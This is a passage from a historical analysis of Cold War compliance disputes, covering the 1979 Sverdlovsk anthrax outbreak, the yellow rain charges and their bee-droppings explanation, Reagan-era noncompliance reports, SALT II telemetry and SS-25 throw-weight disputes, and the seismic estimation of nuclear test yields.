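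The news reached the West through a Russian émigré publication in Frankfurt, which by early 1980 was describing an explosion at a secret military installation and about a thousand deaths. American intelligence was slow to accept this version, according to Wampler and Blanton (2001), in *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak*. In October 1979 the CIA considered an accident at a germ warfare institute only one possible explanation for the rumours, and found too little evidence to blame the deaths on illegal stocks. Analysts then re-examined satellite images and intercepted signals from the spring of 1979. They found signs of roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19, a military site in the south of the city, and of a visit by the Soviet defence minister.

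In March 1980 the Weapon and Space Systems Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Community Assessment of Disease Outbreak in Sverdlovsk* blamed an accident at the compound. The committee reasoned that the number of victims implied more anthrax than any peaceful purpose required, and concluded that the Soviets very probably still had an active weapons programme there. The State Department agreed that weapons stocks were involved but did not think the evidence showed current production.

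The committee also counted Soviet silence as evidence, because the Soviets usually announced natural epidemics. The silence was some evidence, but probably weaker than the committee thought. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biochemist who had long supported a ban on biological weapons, noted that for years the Soviet government had not released even ordinary health statistics (Meselson 1988, *The Biological Weapons Convention and the Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*). A government that secretive might well have kept quiet about a scandal over bad meat.

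American intelligence had suspected Compound 19 of germ weapons research long before the outbreak, and this suspicion was much of the reason it connected the compound with the anthrax deaths in the same city. Someone who thought the Soviets were complying with the convention would have paid more attention to the region's livestock, which had suffered from anthrax since before the 1917 revolution.

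In mid-March the American embassy in Moscow asked for an explanation. Leaks from the White House put the accusation in the press before the Soviets answered. They replied within days that people had eaten meat from infected animals, sold in breach of veterinary rules. Washington rejected this explanation. But experts at the time thought that inhaled anthrax made people ill within days, and the deaths had gone on for nearly two months, so American analysts came to suppose that airborne spores had killed the first victims and meat from infected cattle the later ones.

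### Why Western scientists found the Soviet account plausible

The CIA asked Meselson to review its evidence in 1980, and he doubted that the sources were reliable. They were mostly second-hand reports from Soviet doctors, and they described no intestinal anthrax, although the American theory itself included deaths from infected meat. He also gave weight to Donald Ellis, an American professor who had worked in Sverdlovsk from mid-April to mid-May 1979 and noticed nothing unusual. Ellis's experience counted against the wilder stories of a thousand dead, but it could not help decide between a leak and bad meat, because under either explanation dozens of people were dying of anthrax around him and he had not heard about it.

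In August 1986, after several refusals, Soviet officials let Meselson question four physicians who had gone to Sverdlovsk during the outbreak. Two of them and a colleague toured the United States in April 1988. They said that a plant near the city had failed to sterilise a 29-ton batch of bone meal, which went on sale as animal feed on 25 March 1979. Animals began to fall ill four days later, and their owners illegally slaughtered them and sold the meat. The physicians counted 96 human cases, 79 intestinal and 17 of the skin, and 64 deaths, all among the intestinal cases. Almost a third of the intestinal patients worked at one ceramics factory, where infected meat had supposedly gone on sale on 8 April.

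Meselson called this account "plausible and consistent" with earlier outbreaks, and he had good reasons. A Soviet publication had recorded 35 outbreaks in the Sverdlovsk region between 1956 and 1968. Imported bone meal had given anthrax to hundreds of pigs in Ohio and neighbouring states in 1952. In the Soviet city of Yaroslavl, 27 people had died in 1927, probably from infected sausage. Doctors could hardly tell swallowed anthrax from inhaled anthrax by the symptoms, and the visitors showed autopsy photographs of intestines covered with lesions. They also said the authorities had set up the roadblocks noticed by American intelligence to keep uninspected meat out of the city.

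A participant in a National Academy of Sciences visit to Moscow in October 1986 came to the same view. The resulting memo, *Anthrax Epidemic in Sverdlovsk 1979*, judged the Soviet account "very likely to be true" and dismissed most of the émigré testimony as hearsay. The participant separated the epidemic from the larger question of whether the Soviets were secretly working on germ weapons, and wanted Washington to keep pressing them on that question, but doubted that any Soviet evidence would lead Americans who had already taken strong positions to reverse them publicly.

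Almost all the new evidence came from the Soviet government. Honest doctors would have told a detailed and consistent story, but officials could also have prepared one in seven years. How much the story should have persuaded a listener depended on how likely the listener thought these physicians were to take part in a lie. The Reagan administration thought this quite likely, and told Congress in December 1987 that it still did not believe the account. Meselson and the memo's author thought the Soviet government had become more open under Mikhail Gorbachev. Meselson kept asking to visit Sverdlovsk and wanted more autopsy data, but in 1989 he testified to the Senate that the evidence supported the Soviet explanation.

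### The wind of 2 April 1979

Boris Yeltsin, the first president of post-Soviet Russia, had been Communist Party chief in the Sverdlovsk region in 1979. In February 1992 he told President George Bush that an accident at a biological warfare installation had caused the outbreak. That May a Russian newspaper quoted him as saying the KGB had admitted that "our military developments were the cause". This was strong evidence from someone in a position to know, but Yeltsin gave no details, and the two Russian generals responsible for these matters still doubted that the anthrax had come from the installation.

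Meselson finally took a team to the city in June 1992. Local pathologists had preserved tissue from 42 of the victims, and *New Evidence on the 1979 Soviet Anthrax Epidemic* (Meselson, 1993) reported the results of re-examining it. All 42 victims had bleeding in the lymph nodes of the chest, where inhaled spores do their first damage, but only nine had bleeding in the lymph nodes of the gut. Thirty-nine also had lesions in the stomach or intestines, but most or all of these probably came from bacteria that had spread through the blood. The photographs shown in 1988 would therefore have looked much the same whether the victims had swallowed the anthrax or breathed it in.

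The autopsies showed how the victims had caught the disease but not where the spores had come from. To find the source, Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (*The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, 1994) had to reconstruct the epidemic without the hospital records, which local medical officials said the KGB had confiscated. They started from a list of 68 dead that the Russian government used to compensate families, and checked it against gravestones, pathologists' notes and surviving hospital lists. The sociologist Jeanne Guillemin directed interviews about 43 of the dead and nine survivors, to find out where they had been before they fell ill. The team identified 77 cases, 66 of them fatal.

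The team knew both the home and the workplace of 66 of the 77 patients, including survivors, and mapped where each had probably spent the daytime in the first week of April. Sixty of those locations were in a narrow zone about four kilometres long, running from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city.

Five patients who lived and worked outside the zone helped date the release. They were army reservists who had attended daytime classes at a base next to the compound, starting on Monday 2 April. The first recorded patient fell ill on 4 April, so the release had to fall between those two days. Records from the city's airport showed that between those days the wind blew along the zone only on 2 April, from four in the morning until seven in the evening. It blew that way in fewer than 2% of the reports for the rest of the month. The six villages where livestock had died lay along the same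 line, up to 50 kilometres away.

Meselson called this "definitive proof" in The Moscow Times' *Anthrax Probe Points to Military Lab*, and it is hard to see how bad meat could have produced the same map. Infected meat would not explain why reservists from other parts of the city fell ill, or why people and sheep fell ill along the path of one day's wind, though it might explain the cluster at the ceramics factory, which lay inside the zone.

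The dates of the animal deaths also mattered, because a cloud released on 2 April could not have infected animals in March. The team found papers that mentioned a sheep slaughtered on 28 March and another that died on 3 April, but the earliest animal deaths it found with a documented diagnosis of anthrax were on 5 April. The study could not explain why no victim of inhaled anthrax was younger than 24. The Soviet physicians had said that families saved their meat for the adult who did the heaviest work.

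If everyone inhaled the spores on 2 April, the last fatal case began about six weeks later. Experiments on monkeys had shown that such delays were possible, so infected meat was not needed to explain the later deaths. American intelligence had identified the right source but got several details wrong. A CIA memorandum from about 1980 had cited the Soviets' almost entirely military response to the outbreak as evidence of a weapons accident, but Meselson's team found that soldiers took little or no part in the medical response.

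The number of victims was also weak evidence that the quantity of anthrax was illegal. Meselson and colleagues estimated that the compound had released between a few milligrams and nearly a gram of spores, an amount that legal defensive research might have involved. American specialists thought it must have released pounds. William Patrick, who had worked on biological weapons for the US Army for over 30 years, recalled that he and other experts "hooted" at the estimate.

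The best evidence that the Soviets had broken the convention came from people who knew the programme. Yeltsin told Bush that they had. Ken Alibek, the former deputy director of Biopreparat, which ran much of the Soviet programme under civilian cover, said Compound 19 had produced anthrax on an industrial scale. He told the American documentary series Frontline that workers there had forgotten to replace a filter in an exhaust system. The Russian defence establishment continued to deny the breach. In 1998 a senior general claimed the laboratory had held only a few ampoules of anthrax in 1979, for testing vaccines.

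### The yellow rain charge

During the Vietnam War the CIA recruited an army from the Hmong, a mountain people of northern Laos. After the communists won in 1975, Laotian and Vietnamese troops attacked what was left of it. Hmong refugees in Thailand said that aircraft had released coloured smoke, powder or oily liquid over their villages, and that people then vomited, bled and died. According to *The “Yellow Rain” Controversy* (Tucker, 2001), about 70% of the reports mentioned a yellow liquid whose drops sounded like rain as they fell. By the end of 1981 the refugees had reported a total of 260 attacks and at least 6,500 deaths in Laos. Similar reports came from Cambodia, where the Vietnamese were fighting the Khmer Rouge, and from Afghanistan after the Soviet invasion of December 1979.

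The Carter administration believed the reports and protested to Laos, Vietnam and the Soviet Union in 1979. But its own investigators had trouble identifying the weapon. An Army medical team interviewed refugees that October, and more than half described symptoms that no known chemical weapon would cause. Army chemists tested samples for the standard agents and found none.

People who already believed that the attacks had happened took these results as a sign of an unknown weapon, though the results could also have counted against the stories. In July 1981 an Army toxicologist, Sharon Watson, noticed that the reported symptoms resembled those of poisoning by trichothecenes, toxins produced by moulds that grow on grain. The Soviets had studied these toxins intensively after mouldy grain killed thousands of peasants in 1944. The idea was more believable because this research had given them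 the expertise to make such a weapon.

That same month an intermediary sent a leaf and stem from Cambodia to Chester Mirocha, a plant pathologist at the University of Minnesota. Mirocha reported three trichothecenes in the sample and none in a control from outside the area of the supposed attack. *Yellow Rain* (Robinson, Guillemin and Meselson, 1987) traced the leaf's origin through declassified papers. A Thai officer had given it to the American embassy in March. It reportedly came from an area where Khmer Rouge soldiers had fallen ill, but they had seen no aircraft spraying or chemical shells. A State Department doctor examined patients there and attributed their illness to malaria, other natural diseases and possibly battle fatigue. When the Army passed the sample on, an accompanying note recorded mould and other growth, which mattered because moulds make trichothecenes.

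Watson's agency thought it unwise to publish an unconfirmed result. Richard Burt, who ran the State Department's bureau of politico-military affairs, advised Secretary of State Alexander Haig to withhold it from the press briefly in the interest of "securing the maximum impact". On 13 September 1981, when the laboratory evidence consisted of one analysis of one sample, Haig announced in West Berlin that the United States had "physical evidence" from Southeast Asia of toxins that did not occur there naturally.

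Mirocha then found trichothecenes in four more environmental samples and in blood, urine or tissue from about 20 people. Joseph Rosen, a food scientist at Rutgers University, found them in a yellow powder obtained by the broadcaster ABC News, together with a synthetic compound that might have helped to spread them. In February 1982 the intelligence agencies told the president that the Soviets had developed the toxins and supplied either the poison or the know-how. They conceded that the evidence of the Soviet role was not scientific proof, but found the case "thoroughly convincing". They inferred much of this role, reasoning that Laos and Vietnam could not mass-produce such toxins, so the Soviets must have supplied them. That conclusion follows only if somebody had used the toxins as weapons.

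### What the samples could show

A trichothecene on a leaf might have come from an attack, mould, someone who handled the sample or a laboratory error. Investigators could have ruled out the other sources with secure samples, proper controls and a second laboratory.

Refugees and soldiers usually collected the yellow rain samples and passed them through several hands, so the samples could have been contaminated or altered on the way. Mirocha analysed more than 250 control samples, but Meselson complained that only a small fraction of the results became public. A clean control leaf showed that the toxin was not everywhere, but it did not rule out that mould had produced the toxin on the leaf that tested positive.

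The blood tests had a similar weakness. American officials argued that people outside the attack zones had tested negative, but the officials had not checked whether those people ate the same food as the supposed victims. Villagers might have swallowed the toxins in old grain. Of 26 positive samples from people, 23 dated from the end of the dry season, when food was short and villagers were most likely to eat mouldy grain.

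Haig's claim that the toxins were not native to the region also came into doubt. Canadian scientists found them in the blood of five of 270 Thais who had reported no attack. Watson replied that the Canadians had tested soldiers in Bangkok, whose food came from refrigerators. Moulds could produce one of the toxins there, she argued, so the soldiers were a poor comparison for villagers without electricity. She added that only one of 13 Thai strains of the mould made trichothecenes in the laboratory, and in much smaller amounts than the yellow rain samples contained. But in 1987 British scientists reported that the toxins occurred naturally in Thai food crops.

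Natural contamination could therefore explain small traces, though probably not mass poisoning. A positive test was much weaker evidence of an attack than Haig had suggested.

### Pollen and honeybees

In January 1982 a scientist at Porton Down, the British chemical defence laboratory, put a sample of yellow rain under an ordinary microscope and found that it was almost entirely pollen. Laboratories in several other countries eventually examined more than 50 yellow spots and powders from alleged attacks in Laos and Cambodia, and every one was mainly pollen. American laboratories had been testing such samples since 1979 without finding out what they were made of.

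After microscopy revealed pollen in the samples, American officials still held that yellow rain was a weapon and argued that the pollen was part of it. Nobody had proposed a pollen weapon before then. In November 1982 Watson called yellow rain a "very clever mixture". She said the wet drops would carry toxin through the skin, and the dried pollen would then rise as dust of the right size to lodge in the lungs. Another official, asked why every sample contained pollen, said he had no idea how the Soviets made the stuff. Watson's theory also failed because the dried spots clung together and did not readily turn into dust.

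Meselson began to examine the samples himself. In April 1983 he and a Harvard botanist, Peter Ashton, described the spots over the telephone to Thomas Seeley, a Yale entomologist who had studied bees in Southeast Asia, and Seeley said they sounded like bee droppings. Joan Nowicke, a pollen specialist at the Smithsonian Institution, compared the spots with bee droppings under an electron microscope and found them nearly identical. The pollen came from local plants that bees visit, and the grains were hollow, as they are after a bee has digested them. Neighbouring spots on the same leaf held different mixtures of pollen, which one would expect from different bees but not from a single tank of poison.

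The bee explanation also required showers that looked like rain. In March 1984 Seeley, Meselson and a Thai colleague, Pongthep Akratanakul, watched swarms in Thailand defecate together in flight. The showers lasted several minutes and left hundreds of thousands of spots over an acre or more, and the bees flew so high that the men could hardly see them. Villagers in the Chinese province of Jiangsu had also spoken of "yellow rain" after similar showers in 1976, and some had feared poison from the air until university scientists traced it to bees. Distillations' *The Mystery of Yellow Rain* (2018) describes a 1989 study that suggested why whole swarms do this. Bees in the study lost a fifth of their weight on hot-day flights, apparently to help keep their larvae cool.

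The bees explained the yellow spots but not the toxins or the deaths. Meselson first suggested that villagers fell ill from mouldy food during the season when the bees were flying, and linked their illness to the spots. The first test did not support this idea. William Kucewicz, an editorial writer at the Wall Street Journal, got Meselson to admit that two laboratories had found no trichothecenes in food and bee droppings from the Thai expedition (Kucewicz (1985), in *The ‘Bee Feces’ Theory Undone*). Meselson and his colleagues had left this result out of an article in Scientific American, and he said this was for lack of space. He now suggested that the samples had perhaps never contained any toxins.

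Kucewicz thought this an evasion. It was a change of position, and the article should have mentioned the tests. But the negative result weakened only the idea that the toxins were natural, not the evidence that the supposed weapon was bee droppings. By then, other laboratories had also given Meselson better grounds for doubting Mirocha's findings.

### Failed repetitions and second interviews

The US Army spent about a year developing a reliable test for trichothecenes and then applied it to more than 80 samples from alleged attacks. It found no trichothecenes, even in a yellow powder in which Mirocha had reported relatively large amounts. Porton Down found none in about 50 environmental samples and 20 of blood and urine. French and Swedish defence laboratories also found none.

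The British results were negative, but Britain did not publish them until May 1986. Before then, internal American documents and press reports claimed that Britain was withholding confirmation of the charge to protect its relations with Moscow. People who believed in the attacks again treated official silence as evidence.

Supporters of the charge answered that the toxins had decayed while the samples sat in storage. This objection is reasonable, because a US Navy researcher found that trichothecenes react with plant material and disappear from the surface of a leaf in less than a week. But the leaf that Haig's speech relied on had reached the Americans in March 1981, and Mirocha did not receive it until July. At that rate, the toxins should have disappeared from that leaf too, unless the dose was enormous or the mould on it was still producing them.

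The interviews also proved unreliable when checked. Early interviewers had mostly talked to refugees who said they had seen attacks, and Hmong military leaders in the camps had sometimes chosen whom they met. The refugees usually knew what the Americans wanted to hear, and many hoped for asylum. From November 1983 to October 1985, a joint team from the Defense and State departments worked full time in Thailand checking the stories. Robinson and colleagues quote its telegrams. One man who had claimed to see an attack "with his own eyes" said when questioned again that others had told him about it. A woman whom an earlier interviewer had recorded as a victim denied ever experiencing chemical warfare. A resistance leader who had lived for eight years on Phu Bia, the mountain at the centre of the reported attacks, had never seen one.

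The team investigated at least a dozen new reports between December 1983 and May 1984 and could confirm none of them. Guillemin reviewed 217 interviews from all sources and found only five people who described the full set of symptoms in Haig's report to Congress. Eight per cent mentioned bloody vomiting. Much of the consistency in the picture that had led Watson to trichothecenes came from the officials who put it together.

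By late 1983 the refugees were reporting far fewer attacks. The Reagan administration said American pressure had made the Soviets stop. Meselson answered that reports would also have dropped if interviewers had become less credulous. As with the SA-5 radar in the 1970s, the end of the suspicious activity fit both readings.

### The case for keeping the question open

Mirocha never accepted the bee explanation. In April 1984 he told The Harvard Crimson that it was irrelevant because the leaves on which he had found toxins did not have the yellow spots (*Prof Renews Yellow Rain Controversy*). Tucker describes the first sample as spotted, but if Mirocha was right, bee droppings cannot explain the toxins he found on it.

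Seeley, Meselson and two colleagues replied in a letter to Scientific American (1986) that one of Mirocha's positive samples was a yellow scraping that did consist mainly of pollen. The others included a leaf and some pond water, neither of which was alleged to be the weapon itself. The American government had always described the weapon as a yellow, rainlike substance. If the toxins had arrived in some other form, lethal amounts of it must have fallen on people without their noticing. The letter gives a good answer to what yellow rain was, but it does not explain the toxins on an unspotted leaf, which would have to be explained by mould or a laboratory error. In a 2014 interview Mirocha conceded that he had been unable to run a controlled experiment, but stood by his results.

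Many Hmong also reject the bee-droppings explanation. In 2012 the American radio programme Radiolab presented it as settled to Eng Yang, a Hmong man who said he had survived yellow rain. He answered that his people harvested honey and knew what bee droppings looked like, but the programme did not translate this remark. *Ignorance as Bias* (Hillmer and Yang, 2017) criticises the programme for leaving out evidence on his side. Meselson and Seeley had shown bee droppings to Hmong refugees, none of whom identified them correctly, and some took them for chemical weapons. This result makes honest mistakes about the spots likely, but it is little help in judging the accounts of people who say they watched their relatives die.

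Rebecca Katz and Burton Singer made the most systematic defence of the refugees' accounts in 2007, after Katz had obtained the release of more than 8,500 pages of government records. According to Hillmer and Yang, Katz and Singer found that the pattern of illness fitted mass poisoning better than any natural disease, and that more than 60% of the refugees' reports between 1979 and 1982 agreed with other intelligence, such as known battles and flights. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often mistaken reports would also have agreed, which might be often in a region with constant fighting and many flights. The Defense and State team had also found that three family groups from one village disagreed by several months about the date of the same incident.

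Katz objects that the bees do not live in Afghanistan, where people reported similar attacks. But in 1991 Robert Gates, then the nominee to head the CIA, told the Senate that the agency's charge of Soviet chemical warfare in Afghanistan had been false. If so, the similarity between the Afghan and Laotian accounts suggests that people could report such attacks when no Soviet weapon had been used, and it is no longer evidence of a common weapon.

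Kucewicz relied most on the case of a Khmer Rouge soldier who died in March 1982, a month after shells had exploded near his camp. Mirocha's and Rosen's laboratories, whose other findings nobody had managed to repeat, both found trichothecenes in his tissues. Three specialists, one of them a former CIA yellow rain expert, concluded that a chemical agent had killed him. The toxins were most concentrated in his stomach and intestines, which suggested to Meselson that the soldier had eaten them. Defenders of the charge replied that he could have inhaled large particles and then swallowed them.

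Tucker argues that the dispute over mycotoxins distracted people from a simpler possibility, that Laotian and Vietnamese forces had used some other chemical. Military analysts had agreed early on that some kind of chemical warfare was taking place, and a former Laotian officer said he had flown missions to spray Hmong villages with toxic agents. American commanders had recorded four incidents in 1968 and 1969 in which North Vietnamese or Viet Cong troops seemed to use an unidentified incapacitating chemical. Heavy exposure to such a chemical might have killed the very old and the very young. Bee droppings do not rule any of this out. But Haig had accused the Soviet Union of supplying toxins, and evidence that an ally used a different chemical would not support that charge.

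Alibek said he could not imagine the Soviet Union producing mycotoxins on a large scale without his knowledge. He believed the Soviet programme had given up toxins as battlefield weapons after 1973 because living microbes could cover a larger area. Tucker points out that Alibek did not know every part of a highly compartmented programme, and that the Soviets might have made the toxins in the 1960s. American officials also referred to secret evidence, which Tucker tried and failed to have released. He concludes that the burden of proof now rests on those who say this evidence exists.

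The US government repeated the charge in reports to Congress through the 1980s and had not retracted it when Distillations reviewed the case in 2018. Douglas Feith, a former Reagan administration official, told Tucker that the evidence may not have been enough to convict but did justify a public protest, since waiting for proof would have risked thousands of lives. That is a fair argument for speaking up on weak evidence, but it is a weaker defence of Haig because he did not present the evidence as weak. It also does not explain why the government kept the charge after the evidence had failed.

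### Meselson's part in both disputes

Meselson challenged the American government on both charges. He was right about yellow rain and, for several years, wrong about Sverdlovsk. In 2014, Mirocha cited the anthrax case as a reason to distrust Meselson's bee explanation for yellow rain, and said Meselson had still been calling the outbreak natural in 1992. By then Meselson was leading the team that proved it was not. Wampler and Blanton think Meselson may have made a similar inference himself, trusting the same agencies less about anthrax after seeing how poor the yellow rain evidence was.

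A source's record is a legitimate reason to trust it more or less, but it could not settle either dispute. The agencies were right about the leak at Compound 19 despite their serious mistake about pollen, and Meselson was right that the yellow spots were bee droppings even though he had believed the Soviet physicians about Sverdlovsk.

Meselson's preferences may have influenced how he read the evidence, as the officials' suspicions influenced how they read it. He had worked for the ban on biological weapons and wanted it to survive, and the Soviet physicians' account implied that nobody had broken it. He differed from the officials mainly in that he then spent years trying to get into Sverdlovsk and published his findings even though they contradicted his earlier view.

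The officials were also right in their general belief that the Soviets were willing to break the convention. During the years of the yellow rain reports, the Soviet Union was running a biological weapons programme larger than Washington suspected. This made a Soviet toxin weapon more plausible, but it did not establish what had fallen on the leaves. Outsiders had to wait 13 years to collect the decisive evidence at Sverdlovsk because it was inside a closed city. American laboratories, however, had held the yellow samples since 1979 and could have found the pollen in them with a microscope two years before Haig spoke in Berlin.

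## The Reagan noncompliance reports and the dispute over test yields, 1981–1990

Yellow rain was one of a growing number of charges that the Reagan administration brought against Moscow. The administration also changed the standard for judging an agreement. Earlier presidents had asked whether the United States could detect any cheating large enough to matter, and do so in time to respond. O'Neill records that in 1981 Eugene Rostow, the new director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, promised to seek provisions that would "limit the likelihood of ambiguous situations developing". Rostow granted that nobody could eliminate ambiguity, but he meant to minimize it.

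Rostow came to office with firm views about Soviet aims. In 1976 he had chaired the organising meeting of the Committee on the Present Danger, whose manifesto called a Soviet "drive for dominance" the main threat to the United States and to world peace. The committee's members included Paul Nitze, Richard Pipes and Ronald Reagan. According to Everard's *Arms Control Discourse*, which is critical of the committee, many of its directors took posts in the Reagan administration, which used the Standing Consultative Commission much less than Carter had.

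In February 1985 Reagan told Congress that his administration would accept nothing less than strict compliance with every provision. Suppose an official suspects that the Soviets have tested a 160-kiloton bomb when the limit is 150. Under the older standard, the official would ask what Moscow gained from the extra ten kilotons. Under Reagan's standard, the excess would be a violation regardless of what Moscow gained. Under Rostow's, the treaty would be at fault if nobody could rule out such an excess. O'Neill points out that opponents of arms control could combine Reagan's and Rostow's demands to block almost any agreement, since no monitoring system gives certainty.

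The new standard also had a serious defence in *The Verification Issue* (Dewey 1987), a Heritage Foundation paper that described the change as one from "adequate" to "effective" verification, with more emphasis on on-site inspection. Dewey argued that small, mobile missiles were harder to count than silos, and that Moscow could learn about American compliance from newspapers and congressional hearings while Washington had no such help. He also complained that analysts hesitated to call anything a violation without a kind of proof that satellites were unlikely to supply. That is a reason to act on less than proof, but it is hard to reconcile with a demand for unambiguous evidence.

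Neither standard dealt properly with false alarms, and O'Neill objected to Harold Brown's confidence ratings for the same reason. Those ratings were based on the chance of detecting a violation, and ran from "high" down to "low" (10 to 50%) and "very low" (under 10%). Brown's scale would give a "high" rating to two systems that each catch 95% of violations, even if one raised the alarm over 5% of innocent activities and the other over 50%. Yet an alarm from the first system would multiply the odds of cheating by 19, while an alarm from the second would multiply them by only 1.9.

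### The reports to Congress

Congress used the defence authorisation act for 1984 to demand a report on Soviet compliance, and Reagan sent the first one on 23 January 1984. Its seven findings differed in certainty. The administration called the use of chemical and toxin weapons, the encryption of missile-test data and the failure to give proper notice of a large military exercise violations. It judged a new radar in Siberia "almost certainly" a violation, the SS-16 and SS-25 missiles "probable" violations, and a number of nuclear tests a "likely" violation.

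The administration attached no percentages to words such as "likely" and "probable", so a reader could not tell whether one was weaker than the other. It admitted that the evidence on the SS-16 and the nuclear tests was too ambiguous for a definite conclusion. The SS-16 finding revived a charge David Sullivan had made in the 1970s, this time based on activity at the Plesetsk test range. In each finding, the administration also specified whether the agreement was legally binding or only a political commitment, as some were by then.

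Several departments had to agree on the wording, so a published grade such as "probable" was partly negotiated among them. Robert McFarlane, the national security adviser, chaired the review, and civilian leaders at the Pentagon generally pressed for firmer findings than the State Department wanted. One participant described the process in 1984 as a "knockdown, drag-out, blood-on-the-floor free-for-all", according to Time's *Questions About Soviet Cheating*. McFarlane had to satisfy the Senate without spoiling Reagan's hope of resuming serious negotiations the following year.

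Later that year Reagan sent Congress a much harsher study by his General Advisory Committee, a panel of outsiders, which listed 17 Soviet violations over 25 years. He did not endorse its conclusions. Michael Krepon, a compliance specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, told Time that the Soviets usually exploited ambiguities in treaties and that critics of arms control immediately called this a violation.

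### The twelve charges of 1987

By March 1987 the administration's list had grown to twelve violations or likely violations. Two days later the Arms Control Association, which favours arms control agreements, published a reply to every charge. O'Neill compared the two documents and sorted the charges by what the sides disagreed about.

| Kind of dispute | Charges |
|---|---|
| Factual | mobile missile defences; nuclear tests above 150 kilotons; bombers not dismantled; yellow rain in Cambodia; chemical weapons in Afghanistan; a germ weapons facility at Sverdlovsk |
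| Semantic | "rapid" reloading of missile-defence launchers; encryption that "impedes" verification |
| Both | the payload of the SS-25 missile; the ability of the SA-12 air-defence missile to stop ballistic missiles |
| Neither | the Siberian radar; operating air defences and missile defences at the same time |

The radar falls under "neither" because the association agreed with the administration that it was a violation. The charge about air and missile defences depended on the terms of a secret US-Soviet understanding, so outsiders could not judge it.

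Half of the disputes were purely about facts, but this doesn't show that better intelligence would have ended most of the argument, because the count gives a dispute over a few bombers the same weight as one over a germ weapons programme. Later evidence also supported the factual charge about Sverdlovsk but mostly undermined the one about yellow rain.

Soviet accusations against the United States also included disputes over both facts and wording. Moscow said that Washington had supplied nuclear materials to Israel, and it denied that rebuilding radars in Greenland and at Fylingdales in England counted as permitted "modernization". O'Neill thought that many items on such lists were rhetorical.

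### Encrypted test data and the SS-25

Two of the charges concerned SALT II, which Carter and Brezhnev had signed in June 1979. The Senate never approved the treaty, but both governments said they would respect its limits. By 1984 the Reagan administration treated these pledges as political commitments.

A missile on a test flight radios measurements of its performance to the ground. The United States intercepted this telemetry and used it to work out details such as the missile's weight and how many warheads it could release. SALT II allowed each side to encrypt its telemetry, except where this impeded verification of the treaty. During the early 1980s, the Soviets encrypted much of the telemetry from their new missiles.

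The Americans said so much encryption plainly impeded verification. The Soviets asked them to specify which hidden measurements they needed. The Americans refused because an answer would have shown the Soviets what American stations could intercept and how analysts used it. The Soviets could then say the Americans had not identified any hidden information the treaty entitled them to have.

Each position made sense to the government that held it, and the treaty's wording did not settle which was right. The encryption was also weak evidence that the Soviets were hiding some other violation, because a complying government that did not want its rival to know how accurate its missiles were would encrypt its tests just as a cheating one would. The 1991 START treaty ended the argument by banning almost all encryption and requiring each side to hand over recordings of its telemetry.

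The SS-25 dispute depended partly on the same data. SALT II allowed each side one new type of light intercontinental missile, and the Soviets had already declared the SS-24 as theirs. They described the SS-25 as a modernised version of the SS-13, a 1960s missile. The treaty permitted modernisation as long as certain features, including throw-weight, stayed within 5% of the old missile's. Throw-weight is roughly the weight of everything a missile carries towards its target, including the warhead, the devices that release it and any decoys.

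American analysts concluded that the SS-25's throw-weight exceeded the SS-13's by more than 5%. The Soviets replied that the Americans had underestimated the older missile. Checking this required accurate figures for both missiles, but the Soviets had tested the SS-13 some twenty years earlier and were encrypting the SS-25's test data. The sides also had to agree on which parts of the payload to count, which is why O'Neill listed the dispute as both factual and semantic. In January 1984 the administration called the SS-25 a probable violation, and by December 1985 it had dropped the "probable".

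Later figures support the American view. In the START data exchange, the Soviets declared a throw-weight of 600 kilograms for the SS-13 and 1,000 for the SS-25, a difference of two-thirds. START had its own rules for calculating throw-weight, but another definition would have to be very different to reduce that gap to less than 5%.

A breach of the SS-25 rule was still weak evidence of Soviet aims. The missile carried one warhead and could move by road, which made it harder to destroy in a surprise attack. Both a government that feared such an attack and one that planned to fight a nuclear war would want it. Dewey thought it might carry two or three warheads, which would have made it more threatening, but he left the question open.

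### The end of the SALT II limits

Reagan had promised in 1982 not to undercut the SALT agreements as long as the Soviets showed equal restraint. His advisers disagreed about whether the violations had released him from this promise. In a letter in November 1985, Secretary of Defense Caspar Weinberger urged him not to commit to the SALT limits at his coming summit with Mikhail Gorbachev. The letter leaked to the press before the summit.

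On 27 May 1986 Reagan announced that the United States would base decisions about its nuclear forces on the Soviet threat and no longer on the SALT limits. The Senate had never approved SALT II, which would have expired at the end of 1985 anyway. By then, according to a Gallup poll that Dewey cites, 81% of Americans believed Moscow had not lived up to the treaty. In November the Air Force deployed its 131st bomber equipped with cruise missiles, which put the United States over one of the treaty's ceilings. The Soviets added this to their list of American violations, and O'Neill notes that Washington acknowledged that it was deliberate.

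The spiral model predicts that the Soviets would exceed the limits in return, but in December 1986 they announced that they would keep to them for the time being. They also went on deploying the SS-25, so American firmness had not produced the correction that the deterrence model predicts either.

### The 150-kiloton limit

The charge about nuclear tests concerned a physical quantity, the energy of an explosion, so better measurement could settle it. Much of the evidence for the other charges was secret, disputed or unobtainable.

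Nixon and Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty on 3 July 1974. From the end of March 1976, it limited underground weapon tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the energy of the Hiroshima bomb. The choice of 150 kilotons probably had little to do with verification, according to *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993). The head of the American arms control agency recommended 75 kilotons, Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow, and Henry Kissinger raised this to 150 after learning overnight that the secretary of defense would accept nothing lower. Because bomb designers cannot predict a yield exactly, the two governments also agreed to excuse one or two slight, unintended breaches a year.

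Once both sides had ratified the treaty, each was to give the other the yields of two tests from every geologically distinct testing area, so that the other could calibrate its instruments. But the Senate did not approve the treaty, partly because some senators doubted that the United States could measure Soviet tests well enough. The United States therefore went without data that would have improved its measurements, and did not receive any until June 1988.

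### From a seismic wave to a yield

An underground explosion sends out seismic waves, as an earthquake does. The fastest are P waves, which travel through the Earth's interior by compressing the rock ahead of them, much as sound travels through air. Seismologists measure the size of the P wave at many stations, correct each measurement for the distance the wave travelled, and average the results into a single magnitude. The scale is logarithmic, so an increase of one unit means a wave ten times as large.

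Seismologists then convert the magnitude into a yield, using a formula based on explosions of known size. The Americans had mainly their own tests in Nevada to base it on, and some French tests in the Sahara.

The rock under Nevada is unusually hot, perhaps partly molten, because the region is geologically young and active. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for Congress, explains that this rock absorbs much of a P wave's energy. The main Soviet test site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, lies on old, cold and solid rock that transmits the waves well. The same bomb therefore produces a larger signal in Kazakhstan than in Nevada, and anyone who applies the Nevada formula to a Soviet test will overestimate its yield.

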